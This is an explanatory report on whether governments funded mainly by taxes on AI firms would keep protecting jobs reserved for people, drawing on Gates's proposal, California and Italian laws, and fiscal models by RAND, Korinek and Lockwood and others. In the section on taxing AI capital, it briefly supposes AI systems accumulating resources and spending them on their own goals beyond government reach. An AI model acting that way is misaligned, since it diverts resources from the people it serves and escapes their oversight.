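# Government dependence on AI tax revenue and the protection of human-run sectors

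## What is a protected human sector, and why does it matter who funds the state?

A protected human sector is a group of activities that law, subsidy or public employment keeps in human hands even though artificial intelligence (AI) could do the work more cheaply. The idea comes from a debate about what people will do for a living if AI systems come to outperform them at most paid work. One answer is to let AI take over most of the economy, including factories, software firms and call centres, and to reserve other work for people, such as teaching children, judging cases and caring for the old. The government would have to maintain these protections while drawing more and more of its money from firms in the AI-run part of the economy. Whether it would go on protecting human work therefore depends as much on public finance as on technology.

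In this report, "the AI-run economy" means the firms and activities in which AI systems do most of the work and make most of the operating decisions. "The shield" means the policies that keep the protected human sector in existence.

The most prominent recent proposal for a protected human sector comes from Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates. In an August 2026 essay quoted by The National (2026), Gates predicted that "we'll set aside certain things for only people to do", and called this domain "Human Reserved". Gates compared it to a nature reserve, land that a society could develop but chooses not to. In an interview for Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026), Gates gave childcare and jury service as examples. Some jobs would be reserved for people permanently, and others only for a time, to protect workers who cannot realistically start again, such as factory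 workers late in their careers. Gates had also tried to estimate how much employment a country could save this way, and reached 40% of jobs at the start, "in a very extreme form".

Temporary protection for a 58-year-old factory worker has to last until the worker retires, which may be two or three elections away. Permanent protection has to survive every later change of government and every change in where governments get their money.

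### Three ways to keep work in human hands

The simplest protection is a rule about who may hold a post. California adopted one in August 2026 for California State University, a public system of 22 campuses. Senate Bill 928 requires every faculty employee to be a person, as well as every instructor of record, the teacher formally responsible for a course. The California Assembly Committee on Higher Education's *SB 928 (Cervantes)* (2026), an analysis prepared for legislators, reports that the faculty union feared software would take over its members' duties. According to the bill's author, the university had signed a $17 million contract with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, without the consent of its faculty. Similar laws from 2024 and 2025 already covered the state's community colleges.

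The Senate passed the bill by 37 votes to 0. The Assembly passed it by 74 to 0, according to GovBuddy's *SB 928* (2026), a legislative tracking page. The committee's analysis lists the bill as non-fiscal, so nobody had to find money for it. The votes are therefore weak evidence of how durable such rules are.

Italy has a comparable rule for its courts. Law 132 of 2025 reserves to magistrates every decision on how to interpret the law, how to weigh facts and evidence, and what to order. AI Justice Atlas' *Italy* (2026), part of an Oxford survey of AI in criminal justice, explains that Italian courts may use only AI tools authorised by the Ministry of Justice, and only for organisational or procedural support. It also quotes Gianluca Grasso, a judge at the Court of Cassation, who holds that a decision made entirely by AI would at present be incompatible with the constitution. If Grasso is right,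 repealing the statute would not be enough to allow such decisions. Law 132 also requires members of the intellectual professions, such as lawyers and architects, to use AI only in a supporting role, with human work predominating.

Both laws allow AI as a tool, and Gates takes the same position on education and health care. This is sensible, but requiring the instructor of record to be a person only determines who is responsible for the course. None of the provisions in the committee's summary sets how many lecturers the university must employ, or how many students one lecturer may take on when software does most of the teaching. Those numbers depend on the university's budget, much of which comes from the state. A staffing rule can therefore remain in force while the work it was meant to protect gradually disappears.

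Governments can also pay for human work to continue where AI is legal and cheaper. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *Betting on Humans*, propose a temporary subsidy for entry-level jobs that employers would otherwise cut. A permanent version might pay a human-run newspaper or software company the difference between its costs and those of an AI-run competitor. That difference would tend to grow as AI got cheaper, and the subsidy would have to grow with it.

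The state can also hire people itself. An article in The Sling, an online publication on competition policy, argues for a federal jobs programme over retraining for Americans whom AI displaces. It argues that AI threatens so many labour markets at once that it is unclear what anyone should retrain for, whereas people in government jobs would learn skills they might later sell to private employers. Public employment already covers much of the work that people most want to reserve for humans. Labour proposals from Brookings, a Washington research institute, identify teaching and care as work that humans should do because it builds relationships, and in many countries the state pays a large share of teachers and carers.

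### Subsidy and exclusion

Whether a sector's protection would last depends less on its legal form than on how it costs the government money. Protection by subsidy, which includes wage subsidies and public employment, spends public money to keep human-run work going. Protection by exclusion forbids or limits AI in a sector. It may require no spending, but the government gives up the tax it could have collected on what AI would have produced there.

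Suppose that families in a country spend 100 million a year on private tutors, nearly all of it on wages, and that the treasury takes a quarter of this, or 25 million, in tax. If the law allowed AI tutors, AI firms would capture the whole market, sell far more lessons at home and abroad, and make taxable profits of 160 million. At the same rate, the treasury would collect 40 million. Banning AI tutors therefore costs the treasury 15 million a year, but no budget shows this figure because nobody pays it out.

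Now suppose the government lets the AI firms in and pays human tutors 70 million a year so they can match the AI price. The treasury collects tax from both groups, but the 70 million is a separate line in the budget, where any finance minister looking for savings will see it.

This calculation leaves out a lot, including what the tutors might earn in other work and what families would do with the money they saved. But it shows that excluding AI does not always reduce government revenue. If competition among AI firms held their profits down to 60 million, the tax on those profits would be 15 million, and the ban would leave the treasury 10 million better off. If the firms booked their profits abroad, the treasury would gain even more from the ban. Exclusion reduces revenue where AI would produce a great deal and the government could tax it.

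Real protections often mix the two kinds. California's rule is an exclusion, but the state helps pay the lecturers the rule protects. Although the rule may be non-fiscal on paper, if AI teaching became good and nearly free, it would commit the university to wages it could otherwise cut.

The two kinds tend to fail in different ways. A subsidy usually needs new money each year, and a government can quietly cut its real value by letting prices rise faster than the payment. An exclusion stays in force until someone repeals it, but firms can look for ways around it, and officials can grant exemptions or stop checking. Axios asks what would stop companies from cheating under Gates's proposal, and how a country would protect jobs that its foreign competitors had automated. The second question is especially difficult for exclusions, because a ban on AI accountants at home does little for human accountants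 if clients can send their books abroad.

### Where a government's money comes from

Most government revenue comes from taxes on wages (through income tax and social insurance contributions), spending (through sales or value-added tax), company profits, and assets such as houses and land. Governments also earn income from property they own, including oil royalties, dividends from state companies, and returns on public investment funds.

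A government's tax base is the incomes, purchases, profits or assets it taxes. Revenue is roughly the tax rate multiplied by the base. A government can double a rate and still collect less than before if the base has shrunk by more than half.

AI would affect some of these tax bases more than others. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that machines able to do virtually all economically valuable work may gradually erode the two main tax bases of modern states, labour income and human consumption. They note that advanced economies rely mainly on labour taxes and to a lesser extent on consumption taxes. People who lose their wages stop paying income tax, and unless they get money some other way, they also buy less and so pay less consumption tax. In a shorter companion article, *The future of tax policy* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood conclude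 that the main tax burden will have to shift away from labour. If people are to pay less, the AI-run economy is the obvious source of the remaining revenue.

Some of the income there may be economic rent, which is income beyond what is needed to make the activity that earns it worthwhile. If a barrel of oil sells for $70 and costs $15 to find, pump and ship, including an ordinary return for the investors, the remaining $55 is rent. Rent is attractive to tax because a government could take most of it and the oil would still be produced. Korinek and Lockwood list unimproved land, rights to radio spectrum and unique datasets as other sources of rent. How much of an AI company's profit is rent would depend on how much competition it faces. A firm with the only system that can do a job earns far more rent than one with ten close rivals.

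A rentier state is funded largely by rents, classically from oil sold abroad, and little by taxing its own people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), citing a 1987 volume by Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani, uses such states to illustrate how a government can become more independent of its citizens when it depends less on them. A government that lived on taxes from AI firms would resemble a rentier state in one important respect, since little of its money would come from its people's work. The likeness is otherwise loose, because oil money typically comes from foreign buyers, whereas AI firms might earn much of theirs at home. Unlike an oilfield, an AI firm can also lobby the government or move to another country.

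### The worry

The shield is a political promise that costs money every year, in spending or in forgone tax. At present, a government that let its teachers, nurses and shopkeepers go under would be hurting people whose wages and purchases help to fund it. If nearly all public money came from the AI-run economy instead, the government would gain revenue whenever that economy grew, even into the protected sectors, and would lose little revenue if the protected human sector withered. It might still keep its promise out of conviction or fear of the voters, but its old financial reason to do so would be gone, and it would now have a financial reason to break it. The worry is that governments would eventually act on this new incentive by letting subsidies shrink, exemptions multiply and posts stand empty.

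Several proposals for protecting human work could create this problem. The article in The Sling suggests taxing the profits of firms in industries that displace workers at more than the normal corporate rate. Gates would tax robots and AI tokens (the small units of text in which AI companies measure and sell their systems' output), chiefly to give employers less reason to replace people. Such a tax raises very little if it completely discourages automation, but if automation goes ahead anyway, it may raise a great deal, and the government comes to rely on the automation that the tax was supposed to restrain.

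This form of the worry grew out of two works from 2025. A paper by Kulveit and colleagues describes how people could gradually lose influence over economies, cultures and states that no longer need them. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares governments and companies that live on AI income to rentier states. Neither work focuses on protected sectors. Kulveit and colleagues mention both kinds of protection only briefly, in a list of possible remedies: limits on AI in specific domains, and taxes on AI revenue partly to "subsidize human participation in key sectors". They expect such measures to serve mostly as stopgaps. Drago and Laine come closest to the subject in one paragraph about schoolteachers, which answers the objection that people will always want humans in some jobs.

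## How would dependence on AI revenue weaken the protection?

The worry amounts to an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Growth: the AI-run economy grows faster than the protected human sector.
2. Revenue: government revenue follows, until most of it comes from the AI-run economy.
3. Favour: governments favour the activities that fund them.
4. Cost: the shield costs the AI-run economy something, in taxes or in markets that it may not enter.
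5. Conclusion: the government's commitment to the shield therefore decays.

No single author makes the whole argument. The growth premise comes from Kulveit and colleagues, and the premises about revenue and favour come from both them and Drago and Laine. Kulveit and colleagues also support the cost premise, warning that both kinds of protection sacrifice value and give people a reason to evade the rules.

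Their work concerns citizens in general, so the conclusion about protected sectors is an inference from it. A protected sector is a harder case for the argument because the government has already promised to act against its financial interest there.

### Why the revenue would shift

AI-run firms could grow quickly because they can copy their workers. A company whose AI system handles insurance claims needs only more computers to handle ten times as many, whereas a new human claims handler takes about twenty years to raise and educate. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over a growing part of the economy, partly for this reason and partly because firms that stick to human labour lose customers to cheaper rivals. They also expect investment in human skills to fall early, as people and institutions see which jobs AI is going to take.

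Legal protection can shield human-run sectors from AI competition, but it does little about the other limits on their growth. A protected school still cannot copy its best teacher, and reserving teaching posts for people does not make anyone want to train for them. Human-run output could grow if more people took up the work, or if they used AI as a tool, as the Californian and Italian laws allow. But it seems unlikely to keep up with the output of firms that can add AI workers by buying more computers.

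The argument is less secure in assuming that governments will succeed in redesigning their taxes so that revenue rises with output. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) considers how Britain might tax a largely automated economy, and concludes that ordinary corporate tax would collect almost nothing from the most profitable part. Companies using AI would pay licence fees to its owners and deduct those fees from their taxable profits. Competition would then remove most of the remaining profit. A levy on AI revenue could capture this money, but without one the AI-run economy could become enormous and still provide very little tax revenue. A government in that position would keep its old financial reason to look after human workers, but would have less money to do it with.

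Drago and Laine expect taxes on AI companies and their suppliers to increase the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes. By their figures, that share was 11.5% in 2022 in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A sign that their prediction was coming true would be a government that relied on these companies as Norway relies on oil, for about 30% of its revenue, or as Saudi Arabia does, for about 75%.

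### What a government gets from its people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state has less financial reason to look after its citizens as AI supplies more of its tax revenue. They say a state funded mainly by AI profits would have "little incentive to ensure citizens' representation" and could roll back its citizens' power more easily. A government that does not need its people's labour has less reason to worry that they will strike or emigrate.

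The blogger Scott Alexander makes a historical version of this argument in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism*. Under capitalism, he argues, powerful countries have needed strong economies, and strong economies have needed educated workers with a good deal of freedom. Once those workers had enough power, they demanded democracy and then a share of the wealth. Cheap AI labour would remove much of that pressure, though Alexander adds that established democracies might carry on without it for at least a while.

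Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, repeat the argument and conclude that governments should tax AI tokens soon, before the incentive to look after citizens has gone. They do not discuss how such a tax could itself weaken that incentive. By their own account, governments lose it because they come to depend on taxes from AI, and a token tax that raised a lot of money would be another such tax. Passing it early would help only if something also bound the government to spend the proceeds on people.

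Drago and Laine explain most fully why the source of a government's revenue should matter. They think that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten a ruler's hold on power, by voting or by revolt. AI that replaces labour would remove the financial reason. A government that pays for a school gets some of the cost back in the taxes pupils later pay on their wages. It would get none of the cost back this way if the pupils never earned a taxable wage.

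Drago and Laine apply this reasoning to schoolteachers. They accept that most parents would probably prefer a human teacher, but argue that this demand may last while the government loses its incentive to fund schools.

This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks demand alone will save teaching, but it is less convincing as a prediction that schools will close. Parents with enough money could hire human teachers themselves, so the prediction holds only if most families are also too poor to do so. Drago and Laine expect this because they think most people will lose their wages and governments will have little reason to replace that income. But a government that shared AI income generously could enable parents to pay for human teaching even if it funded no schools.

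Governments also spend heavily on people who will never repay them. Few pensioners go back to work after a hip replacement, for example. Yet *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) cites a European Commission projection that age-related public spending in the EU will rise by 1.2 percentage points of GDP between 2022 and 2070. Pensioners vote, and Drago and Laine would say that this spending reflects their hold over politicians. That may be right, but it still means that a group can keep its public funding long after it has stopped being a good investment.

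### Moving the burden onto the state

Protected work would also change where people's security comes from. Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one social system to make up for the failings of another shifts the burden without removing it. For example, if AI takes over most paid work, citizens may vote to tax AI and distribute payments to people. Their livelihoods would then depend on the state instead of on employers who needed them, and the state would depend on AI for its money.

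The same reasoning applies to the laws protecting human-run sectors, although Kulveit and colleagues do not spell this out. Nurses can bargain for better pay today because hospitals cannot run without them. If an AI system could do the job and only a law kept it out, a nurses' strike would give the government a reason to repeal the law. Protected workers might be well paid and widely admired, but they would have little to bargain with except the support of voters and politicians.

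AI firms would also have reasons to want the protection removed. If they pay most of the taxes, they pay for most of any subsidy, and an exclusion closes a market to them. Kulveit and colleagues' warning about circumvention becomes more relevant as AI gets cheaper, because both the firm and its customers then gain more from finding a way around an exclusion. Firms that can move abroad could push harder for the protection to be removed. But a cost to AI firms matters to the argument mainly if it also becomes a serious cost to the government, which depends on the kind of protection.

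### A worked example

In a hypothetical country, the protected human sector produces 40 units of output a year and the AI-run economy produces 60. Human-run output grows by 1% a year and AI-run output by 10%. Prices stay constant. The government taxes all output at 30% and pays the human sector a subsidy worth 20% of that sector's output. These numbers are invented to show how each premise affects the budget.

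| | At the start | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Human-run output | 40 | 48.8 |
| AI-run output | 60 | 403.6 |
| Government revenue | 30 | 135.7 |
| Human sector's share of revenue | 40% | 10.8% |
| Cost of the subsidy | 8 | 9.8 |
| Subsidy as a share of revenue | 26.7% | 7.2% |

The human-run sector produces 22% more than it did at the start, but the AI-run sector has grown so much that the human-run share of tax revenue has fallen from 40% to 10.8%. This has shifted the government's interests toward the AI-run sector. At the start, an extra 1% of AI-run output would have brought in 0.18 units of tax, and an extra 1% of human-run output 0.12. After 20 years the figures are 1.21 and 0.15, so the same percentage gain brings in about eight times as much tax from the AI-run sector as from the human-run one.

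This supports the argument so far, but the subsidy has also fallen from 26.7% of revenue to 7.2%, so the government can keep its full promise with a much smaller part of its budget. The sector pays 30% of its output in tax and receives 20% in subsidy, so the subsidy always costs two thirds of what the sector pays in. Whatever the growth rates, if the sector's tax becomes a small part of the budget, its subsidy does too.

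Assuming a fixed subsidy rate may be too optimistic, since human work will need more help to compete as AI gets cheaper. But after 20 years the government could raise the subsidy from 20% to 74% of human-run output before it took up as large a share of the budget as it did at the start. Assuming constant prices is also a simplification. If human services became 5% more expensive each year relative to AI-run goods, the human-run sector's share of revenue would fall only to 24%, and the 20% subsidy would take 16% of the budget.

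Bastani and colleagues test this more realistically by modelling the 27 countries of the European Union, where labour income is taxed at about 37% and capital income at about 20%, and where the state pays for labour-intensive services such as health care and education. In their main scenario, the share of tasks done by machines and software rises by 5 percentage points in the private sector and 2.5 points in public services. If governments hold the quantity of public services fixed, the budget deficit falls by 1.54 percentage points of value added, a measure of total output. If they let services grow in line with what households want, the deficit rises by 0.87 points, even though the economy has grown by 12%.

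Nearly all of that rise comes from income moving from wages to capital, which is taxed more lightly. The growing relative cost of services, known as Baumol's cost disease, adds less than 0.1 points. It occurs because providers of services that depend on human labour have to pay the higher wages of a richer economy but save less from automation.

The worked example avoids both problems because it assumes that AI-run and human-run output are taxed at the same rate and that the human sector grows far more slowly than everything else. But a richer population might want smaller classes and more carers. In Bastani and colleagues' main scenario, public services could grow by 7.3% without adding to the deficit, while households would want them to grow by 11.3%. A government could therefore find it easy to preserve its current human sector and still struggle to provide as much human care as voters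 want.

Even so, the result complicates the argument, because the same growth that makes the human sector unimportant to the treasury also makes it cheap to subsidise. To conclude that the protection weakens, one must also show either that a richer government would have a motive to stop paying or that the cost of protection grows along with the AI-run economy.

### Why would a richer government stop paying?

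A small share of revenue does not by itself give a government a reason to neglect the human sector. A finance minister with another million to spend should ask how much revenue it will bring in, and a small sector can offer a high return. Drago and Laine argue that money spent on people will bring in less than money spent on AI. If they are right, a government that cared only about revenue would neglect people even while they supplied 40% of it. Otherwise, a fall in their share to 10.8% would give it no new reason to do so.

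Governments care about more than revenue, and above all about staying in office. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, dispute Kulveit and colleagues' claim that taxing AI would make states unresponsive to their citizens. They rely partly on selectorate theory, which explains leaders' actions by whose support they need to keep power. A dictator may need only a few generals and can pay them off individually. An elected leader needs about half the voters, which is too many to bribe, so the cheapest way to keep their support is to provide things that benefit everyone. On this account, who pays the taxes matters little as long as the same people choose the leader. Goldstein and Salib also expect voters to demand redistribution if AI displaces human labour on a large scale, because the people who need it would no longer be just a poor minority.

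This is a strong objection to the idea that a government would abandon its citizens once it stopped needing their taxes. It is a weaker reason to think the government would keep protecting human-run sectors, because a government can respond to its citizens and still end that protection. Voters who lose their wages need an income, but cash payments could provide one without any protected jobs. If AI teaching became excellent and nearly free, a party might offer to end the subsidy for human teachers and divide the money among all voters. Teachers would object, as would parents who wanted human teachers, but the rest of the electorate might accept.

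The people in power might also have a personal motive to weaken the protection. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson grants that states lose an incentive to put citizens first once citizens' labour has no economic value. He thinks power would then go to a fairly small number of capital owners, business executives and officials, so not everyone would lose it. If these people owned shares in AI firms, or hoped to work for them, they could gain personally from opening protected markets even when the budget did not need the revenue. This motive would depend more on who holds power and what they own than on the source of the government's revenue.

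Davidson also thinks people could respond to gradual disempowerment as it happened, since it would be slow enough for them to see and understand. This is plausible for large changes, such as the loss of the vote, but less so when protection weakens through unfilled posts and a subsidy that lags behind prices. Each of these changes is small, and by the time they add up, many of the people who would have defended the sector may have left it.

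### When exclusion becomes expensive

Protecting the human sector by excluding AI could create the missing cost. If the government in the worked example banned AI from the sector instead of paying a subsidy, the ban's cost would be the gap between the sector's output after 20 years, 48.8, and what its output would have been if AI had been allowed in.

If the sector would have grown at 10% a year with AI, like the rest of the AI-run economy, its output would have reached 269. The ban has then reduced the country's output by 220 units and tax revenue by 66 units, about 49% of what the government actually collects. Even a government with no hostility towards human workers could be tempted to lift the ban, because doing so could raise its revenue by about half without raising any tax rate.

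But cheaper production does not create unlimited demand. If demand for the sector's output would have grown by only 3% a year, output would have reached 72, and the forgone tax would be 7 units, or about 5% of revenue. Even these figures may be too high, because families who spent more on services such as AI tutoring might spend less on other things that the government taxes.

The two cases also diverge over time. With growth of 10%, the forgone tax keeps rising towards two thirds of actual revenue. With growth of 3%, it peaks at about 5.4% in the sixteenth year and then declines, because the rest of the economy outgrows the market that the ban closed. An exclusion becomes a lasting burden on the budget only if the closed market would have grown as fast, or nearly as fast, as the AI-run economy.

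Some of Bastani and colleagues' scenarios resemble a ban on AI in public services, although the study wasn't designed to estimate the cost of one. These scenarios allow further automation in the private sector but none in public services. With the quantity of services fixed, the deficit falls by 1.29 points, compared with 1.54 if public services automate too, so keeping the services human costs the budget a quarter of a point. When services follow demand, the deficit rises by 0.83 points instead of 0.87. Keeping the services human then helps the budget very slightly, relative to the size of the economy, because the state collects more tax on a nurse's wages than on the capital that would have replaced the nurse. However, the economy grows by 11% instead of 12.3%. A government that moved its taxes from wages to AI would lose the small budget advantage of keeping services human.

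The jobs that people most often propose to reserve for humans tend to have limited demand. A country needs only so many jurors, and the number of small children limits how much childcare anyone will buy. Keeping AI out of this work would probably cost the treasury little, even after decades of growth. But the revenue forgone by banning AI in software or engineering could keep growing for as long as the AI-run economy did, because AI firms could otherwise sell a rapidly growing output to customers all over the world.

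## How far could government revenue shift from people to AI?

The worked example assumed that a government could tax AI-run output as easily as human-run output. Real governments, however, still get most of their money from people's work. *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026), a brief from the American research organisation RAND, puts taxes on labour at about two thirds of US federal revenue. Korinek and Lockwood's article for Brookings gives about three quarters. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), a longer RAND study, reaches 84% for 2024 by counting all individual income tax and payroll tax. That figure probably overstates dependence on work, since people also pay income tax on dividends, capital gains and business profits.

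Consumption taxes bring in little for the US federal government. Many other rich countries raise much more through a value-added tax (VAT), but people pay that too. For revenue to shift to AI, wages would have to lose most of their share of national income, and governments would have to find a way to tax whatever replaced them. It is quite possible that wages would shrink that much and governments would fail to tax what replaced them.

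### What the treasury loses with a salary

Wenger cites an estimate that AI could displace 10 to 15% of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, with lawyers, software developers and other highly paid workers hit hardest. The budget depends heavily on these workers because they pay a large share of taxes.

In RAND's framework, the government's revenue loss depends on whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI firms can charge monopoly prices, which gives four scenarios. Suppose an analyst earns $200,000, on which the government collects $80,000 in income and payroll taxes, and AI then takes over the job. A firm with a monopoly on the AI could charge the employer nearly the whole salary. If that firm had no costs, the 21% US corporate tax would raise about $42,000. If several firms offered equally good AI, competition would push the price down towards the cost of running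 it, leaving almost no profit to tax.

| Tax collected (previously $80,000) | AI sold at a monopoly price | AI sold at cost |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst finds a new job at the same pay | $122,000 | $80,000 |
| Analyst finds no new job | $42,000 | $0 |

These figures are invented, but Price and Suresh's simulations support the same conclusion. They find that higher corporate profits would not make up for the lost taxes on labour, and that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour. Cheap AI could reduce revenue further by undercutting existing companies and shrinking the profits the government taxes now. Even if displaced workers found new jobs at similar pay, Price and Suresh expect a fiscal shock equivalent to a recession. The table doesn't show this shock because it ignores the time people spend out of work.

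The government depends on taxing AI profits and gets nothing from the analyst, as the argument describes, only if the analyst stays unemployed and AI companies charge monopoly prices. If the analyst finds another job, the government can still tax their wages. If the analyst stays unemployed but AI is cheap, the government has neither wages nor profits to tax, so it is short of revenue rather than dependent on AI.

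When AI is cheap, however, the employer saves nearly $200,000, and competition should eventually lead it to pass the saving on to customers as lower prices. Customers can then spend that money on something else. A government with a broad consumption tax would collect part of that spending, but the US federal government has no such tax.

Price and Suresh recommend relying less on labour income and more on corporate and excise taxes. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets*, OpenAI similarly wants governments to tax automated labour and the returns that AI brings to capital, because payroll tax revenue will otherwise fall as AI replaces workers. This is reasonable advice for a government worried about a shortfall, but if it works, the government comes to depend on AI revenue, as it would with Irwin and colleagues' token tax.

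### How far would wages have to fall?

The labour share, the part of national income that people receive for work, has already fallen in the United States. Employee pay and benefits make up roughly half of US gross domestic income, down from a peak around 1970. Broader measures of the labour share are several percentage points higher, partly because they count some of what self-employed people earn.

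In a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) model how far AI could lower the labour share by 2030. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, the economy grows by 15% a year, and the labour share falls from 60% to 45%.

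A 15-point fall in four years would be very large, but wages would still supply most of the revenue from taxes on income. The table below applies the European tax rates that Bastani and colleagues use, about 37% on labour income and 20% on capital income, and leaves out consumption taxes.

| Labour share of income | Tax from labour, % of income | Tax from capital, % of income | Labour's share of this revenue |
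|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22.2 | 8.0 | 74% |
| 45% | 16.7 | 11.0 | 60% |
| 35% | 13.0 | 13.0 | 50% |
| 10% | 3.7 | 18.0 | 17% |

At these rates, the labour share would have to fall to about 35% before taxes on capital raised as much as taxes on work. Much of that capital would be unrelated to AI, such as shops, houses and ordinary factories. A government that raised taxes on capital would reach that point sooner. If it taxed both kinds of income at 37%, the two would raise equal amounts once the labour share fell to 50%.

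The think tank ITIF (2026) considers such large falls very unlikely. It argues that displaced workers will mostly move into other occupations, as they did in earlier waves of technological change, and that governments should therefore leave the tax base alone. It estimates that revenue would fall only if the labour share dropped from 57% to about 52% in a single year, and that growth would then make up the loss.

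ITIF is probably right that growth could cover a moderate fall. In the table, tax drops from 30.2% of income to 27.7% when the labour share falls from 60% to 45%, so an economy that had grown by 9% would raise as much money as before. But the argument about protected sectors concerns the source of revenue rather than the amount, and a government could collect more money every year while a shrinking share of it came from work.

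The appeal to history is also weaker than it looks. Farm workers could move into factories because machines could not yet do factory work. If AI can learn a new occupation about as quickly as a displaced worker can, there may be few jobs to move to except those that law or subsidy reserves for people. The protected human sector would then be one of the main things keeping the labour share from falling.

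### Korinek and Lockwood's model

Korinek and Lockwood ask what a government should tax if the labour share keeps falling towards zero. People in their model differ in how productive they are at work and in how much capital they own at the start. Output depends on capital and labour in the standard way:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is the general level of productivity, and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. The labour share is therefore 1 − α.

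In the model, the government can tax wages, consumption, income from capital, and the capital that people own at the start. Each tax has a single rate that never changes. The government may also own capital, and it pays everyone the same sum out of what it collects. It chooses the tax rates to maximise the total welfare of its people, counting each person equally. Nobody lobbies the government or votes it out.

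Taxing wages has two limits. The government cannot collect more than people earn, and people work less as the tax on their wages rises. How much less depends on ε, the elasticity of labour supply. If ε is 0.5, a 1% cut in what people keep from an hour's work reduces the hours they work by about 0.5%. The most that a government can ever collect from wages, as a share of output, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

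With ε at 0.5 and a labour share of two thirds, the most the government could raise by taxing wages is 50% of output, at a tax rate of 75%. With a labour share of 10%, the maximum is 9.5% of output, even though the revenue-maximizing rate rises to 95%. With a labour share of 1%, it is just under 1%. This maximum approaches zero as capital's share approaches one.

Korinek and Lockwood point out that wages could rise in absolute terms even as labour's share of income fell. If that share fell from 60% to 10% while output grew tenfold, total wages would rise by two thirds. A government could then pay for today's schools and hospitals from taxes on work alone. But those taxes would be small compared with what it could raise from other sources, and the argument that governments favour whoever pays the taxes depends on that comparison.

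The model has only one kind of output, so it has no separate human-run sector. A country that reserved enough work for people could keep its labour share from approaching zero, provided that customers kept buying what they produced. But taxing wages that the government itself pays doesn't give it a new source of revenue. If a state school pays a teacher $60,000 and the teacher pays $15,000 of it back in tax, the treasury has still spent $45,000. A protected sector made up mostly of public employees would therefore keep the measured labour share up without doing much to keep the government financially dependent on work.

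The government Korinek and Lockwood describe also gives people money rather than jobs. They cite Korinek and Juelfs, who find that requiring people to work for payments makes sense only when work has benefits that workers overlook, such as social connection or political stability. Otherwise people are better off receiving the same payment and deciding for themselves whether to work. An economist who accepted this would ask how human teaching benefits pupils or society before agreeing to subsidise it.

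### Taxing what people buy

In what Korinek and Lockwood call Stage 1, AI has taken over most work but people still account for most consumption. They conclude that consumption taxes should become the main source of revenue at this stage. A constant consumption tax has the same effect as taxing wages and initial wealth together. For example, a 25% tax on top of every price takes a fifth of people's purchasing power, whether they earned the money or already owned it. Taxing the ordinary return to capital plays only a supporting role at this stage because it penalises saving. A constant consumption tax avoids this problem, since people pay the same rate whether they spend now or in ten years.

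The change would be large but conceivable. US taxes at all levels of government come to about 25% of GDP. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that raising that much from a single tax would require a rate of about 37.5% on consumption or about 31% on personal income.

A government that relied on consumption taxes would still have a financial interest in its people, since it would lose revenue if they stopped buying things. But many of them would be spending money the government had given them, which would weaken that interest. Suppose a household has no wages and spends all of the $27,500 a year it receives from the state. With a consumption tax of 37.5%, it buys goods worth $20,000 and pays $7,500 in tax. The treasury gets back just over a quarter of what it paid out, so it could not profit by paying the household more.

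The money to support such households would have to come from people spending income from other sources, who in an economy without wages would mostly be owners of capital. The treasury would want to keep these owners in the country and spending freely, but it would have no comparable reason to care whether a nursery employed human carers. In the model's limiting case, the government raises the consumption tax without limit and shares out the proceeds, so that everyone consumes the same amount. Nearly all consumption then depends on government payments, and the tax mostly collects money that the government has just paid out, even though it appears to make the government depend on its people.

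Still, a consumption tax would remove some of the financial pressure to end exclusions. It takes a percentage of what people spend, whether they hire a human tutor or an AI one. If AI tutoring were much cheaper, families would spend less on lessons and more on other things, so the total tax would stay about the same. Governments also usually exempt exports from consumption taxes, so they would collect nothing directly when AI tutors taught pupils abroad, though they would gain later if the AI firm's owners spent their profits at home. A ban on AI tutors would therefore tend to cost the treasury less under a consumption tax than under a tax on AI profits, although it might cost families as much under either tax.

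### Taxing AI capital directly

Consumption taxes fail if most of what the economy produces never reaches a human consumer. Korinek and Lockwood call this Stage 2. It could arise because a few owners of AI already have all they want and reinvest the rest, or because AI systems accumulate resources for their own purposes. The tax scholar Bogenschneider says in Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* that only humans pay sales tax, VAT and property tax. That is too strong for property tax, which companies also pay on their buildings, but an AI system that spends its income on more computers does not buy consumer goods.

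For this stage, Korinek and Lockwood imagine an AI entity that owns all the capital. Each year it spends some of its resources on its own goals, and the government cannot tax that spending. The government takes a fixed percentage of what remains, and the AI reinvests the rest. People have no other income, so their consumption equals the tax revenue. A higher tax rate raises revenue now but leaves less capital to grow and be taxed later, just as cutting more trees in a forest this year leaves fewer to grow for the next.

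Suppose the AI's capital is worth 100 and would grow to 120 in a year, after the AI's spending. A 4% tax would bring in 4.8 and leave 115.2 to grow. A 10% tax would bring in 12, but the capital would grow by 8% a year instead of 15.2%. After about 15 years, the lower rate would bring in more each year. After 20 years it would bring in 81, compared with 56 at the higher rate.

The more patient people are, the lower the best annual tax rate. In the simplest version of the model, that rate equals 1 − β, where β is the value people place today on consumption a year from now. Economists commonly estimate that people discount later consumption by about 4% a year, which would make the best tax rate about 4% too.

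In the simplest version of the model, the best tax rate does not depend on how fast AI capital grows. Faster growth increases the reward for saving, but it also means that people will be richer later and have less need to save now, and these effects cancel exactly. When Korinek and Lockwood assume that people care more about steady consumption over time, and that AI capital grows by 20% a year before tax, the best rate rises to about 11%.

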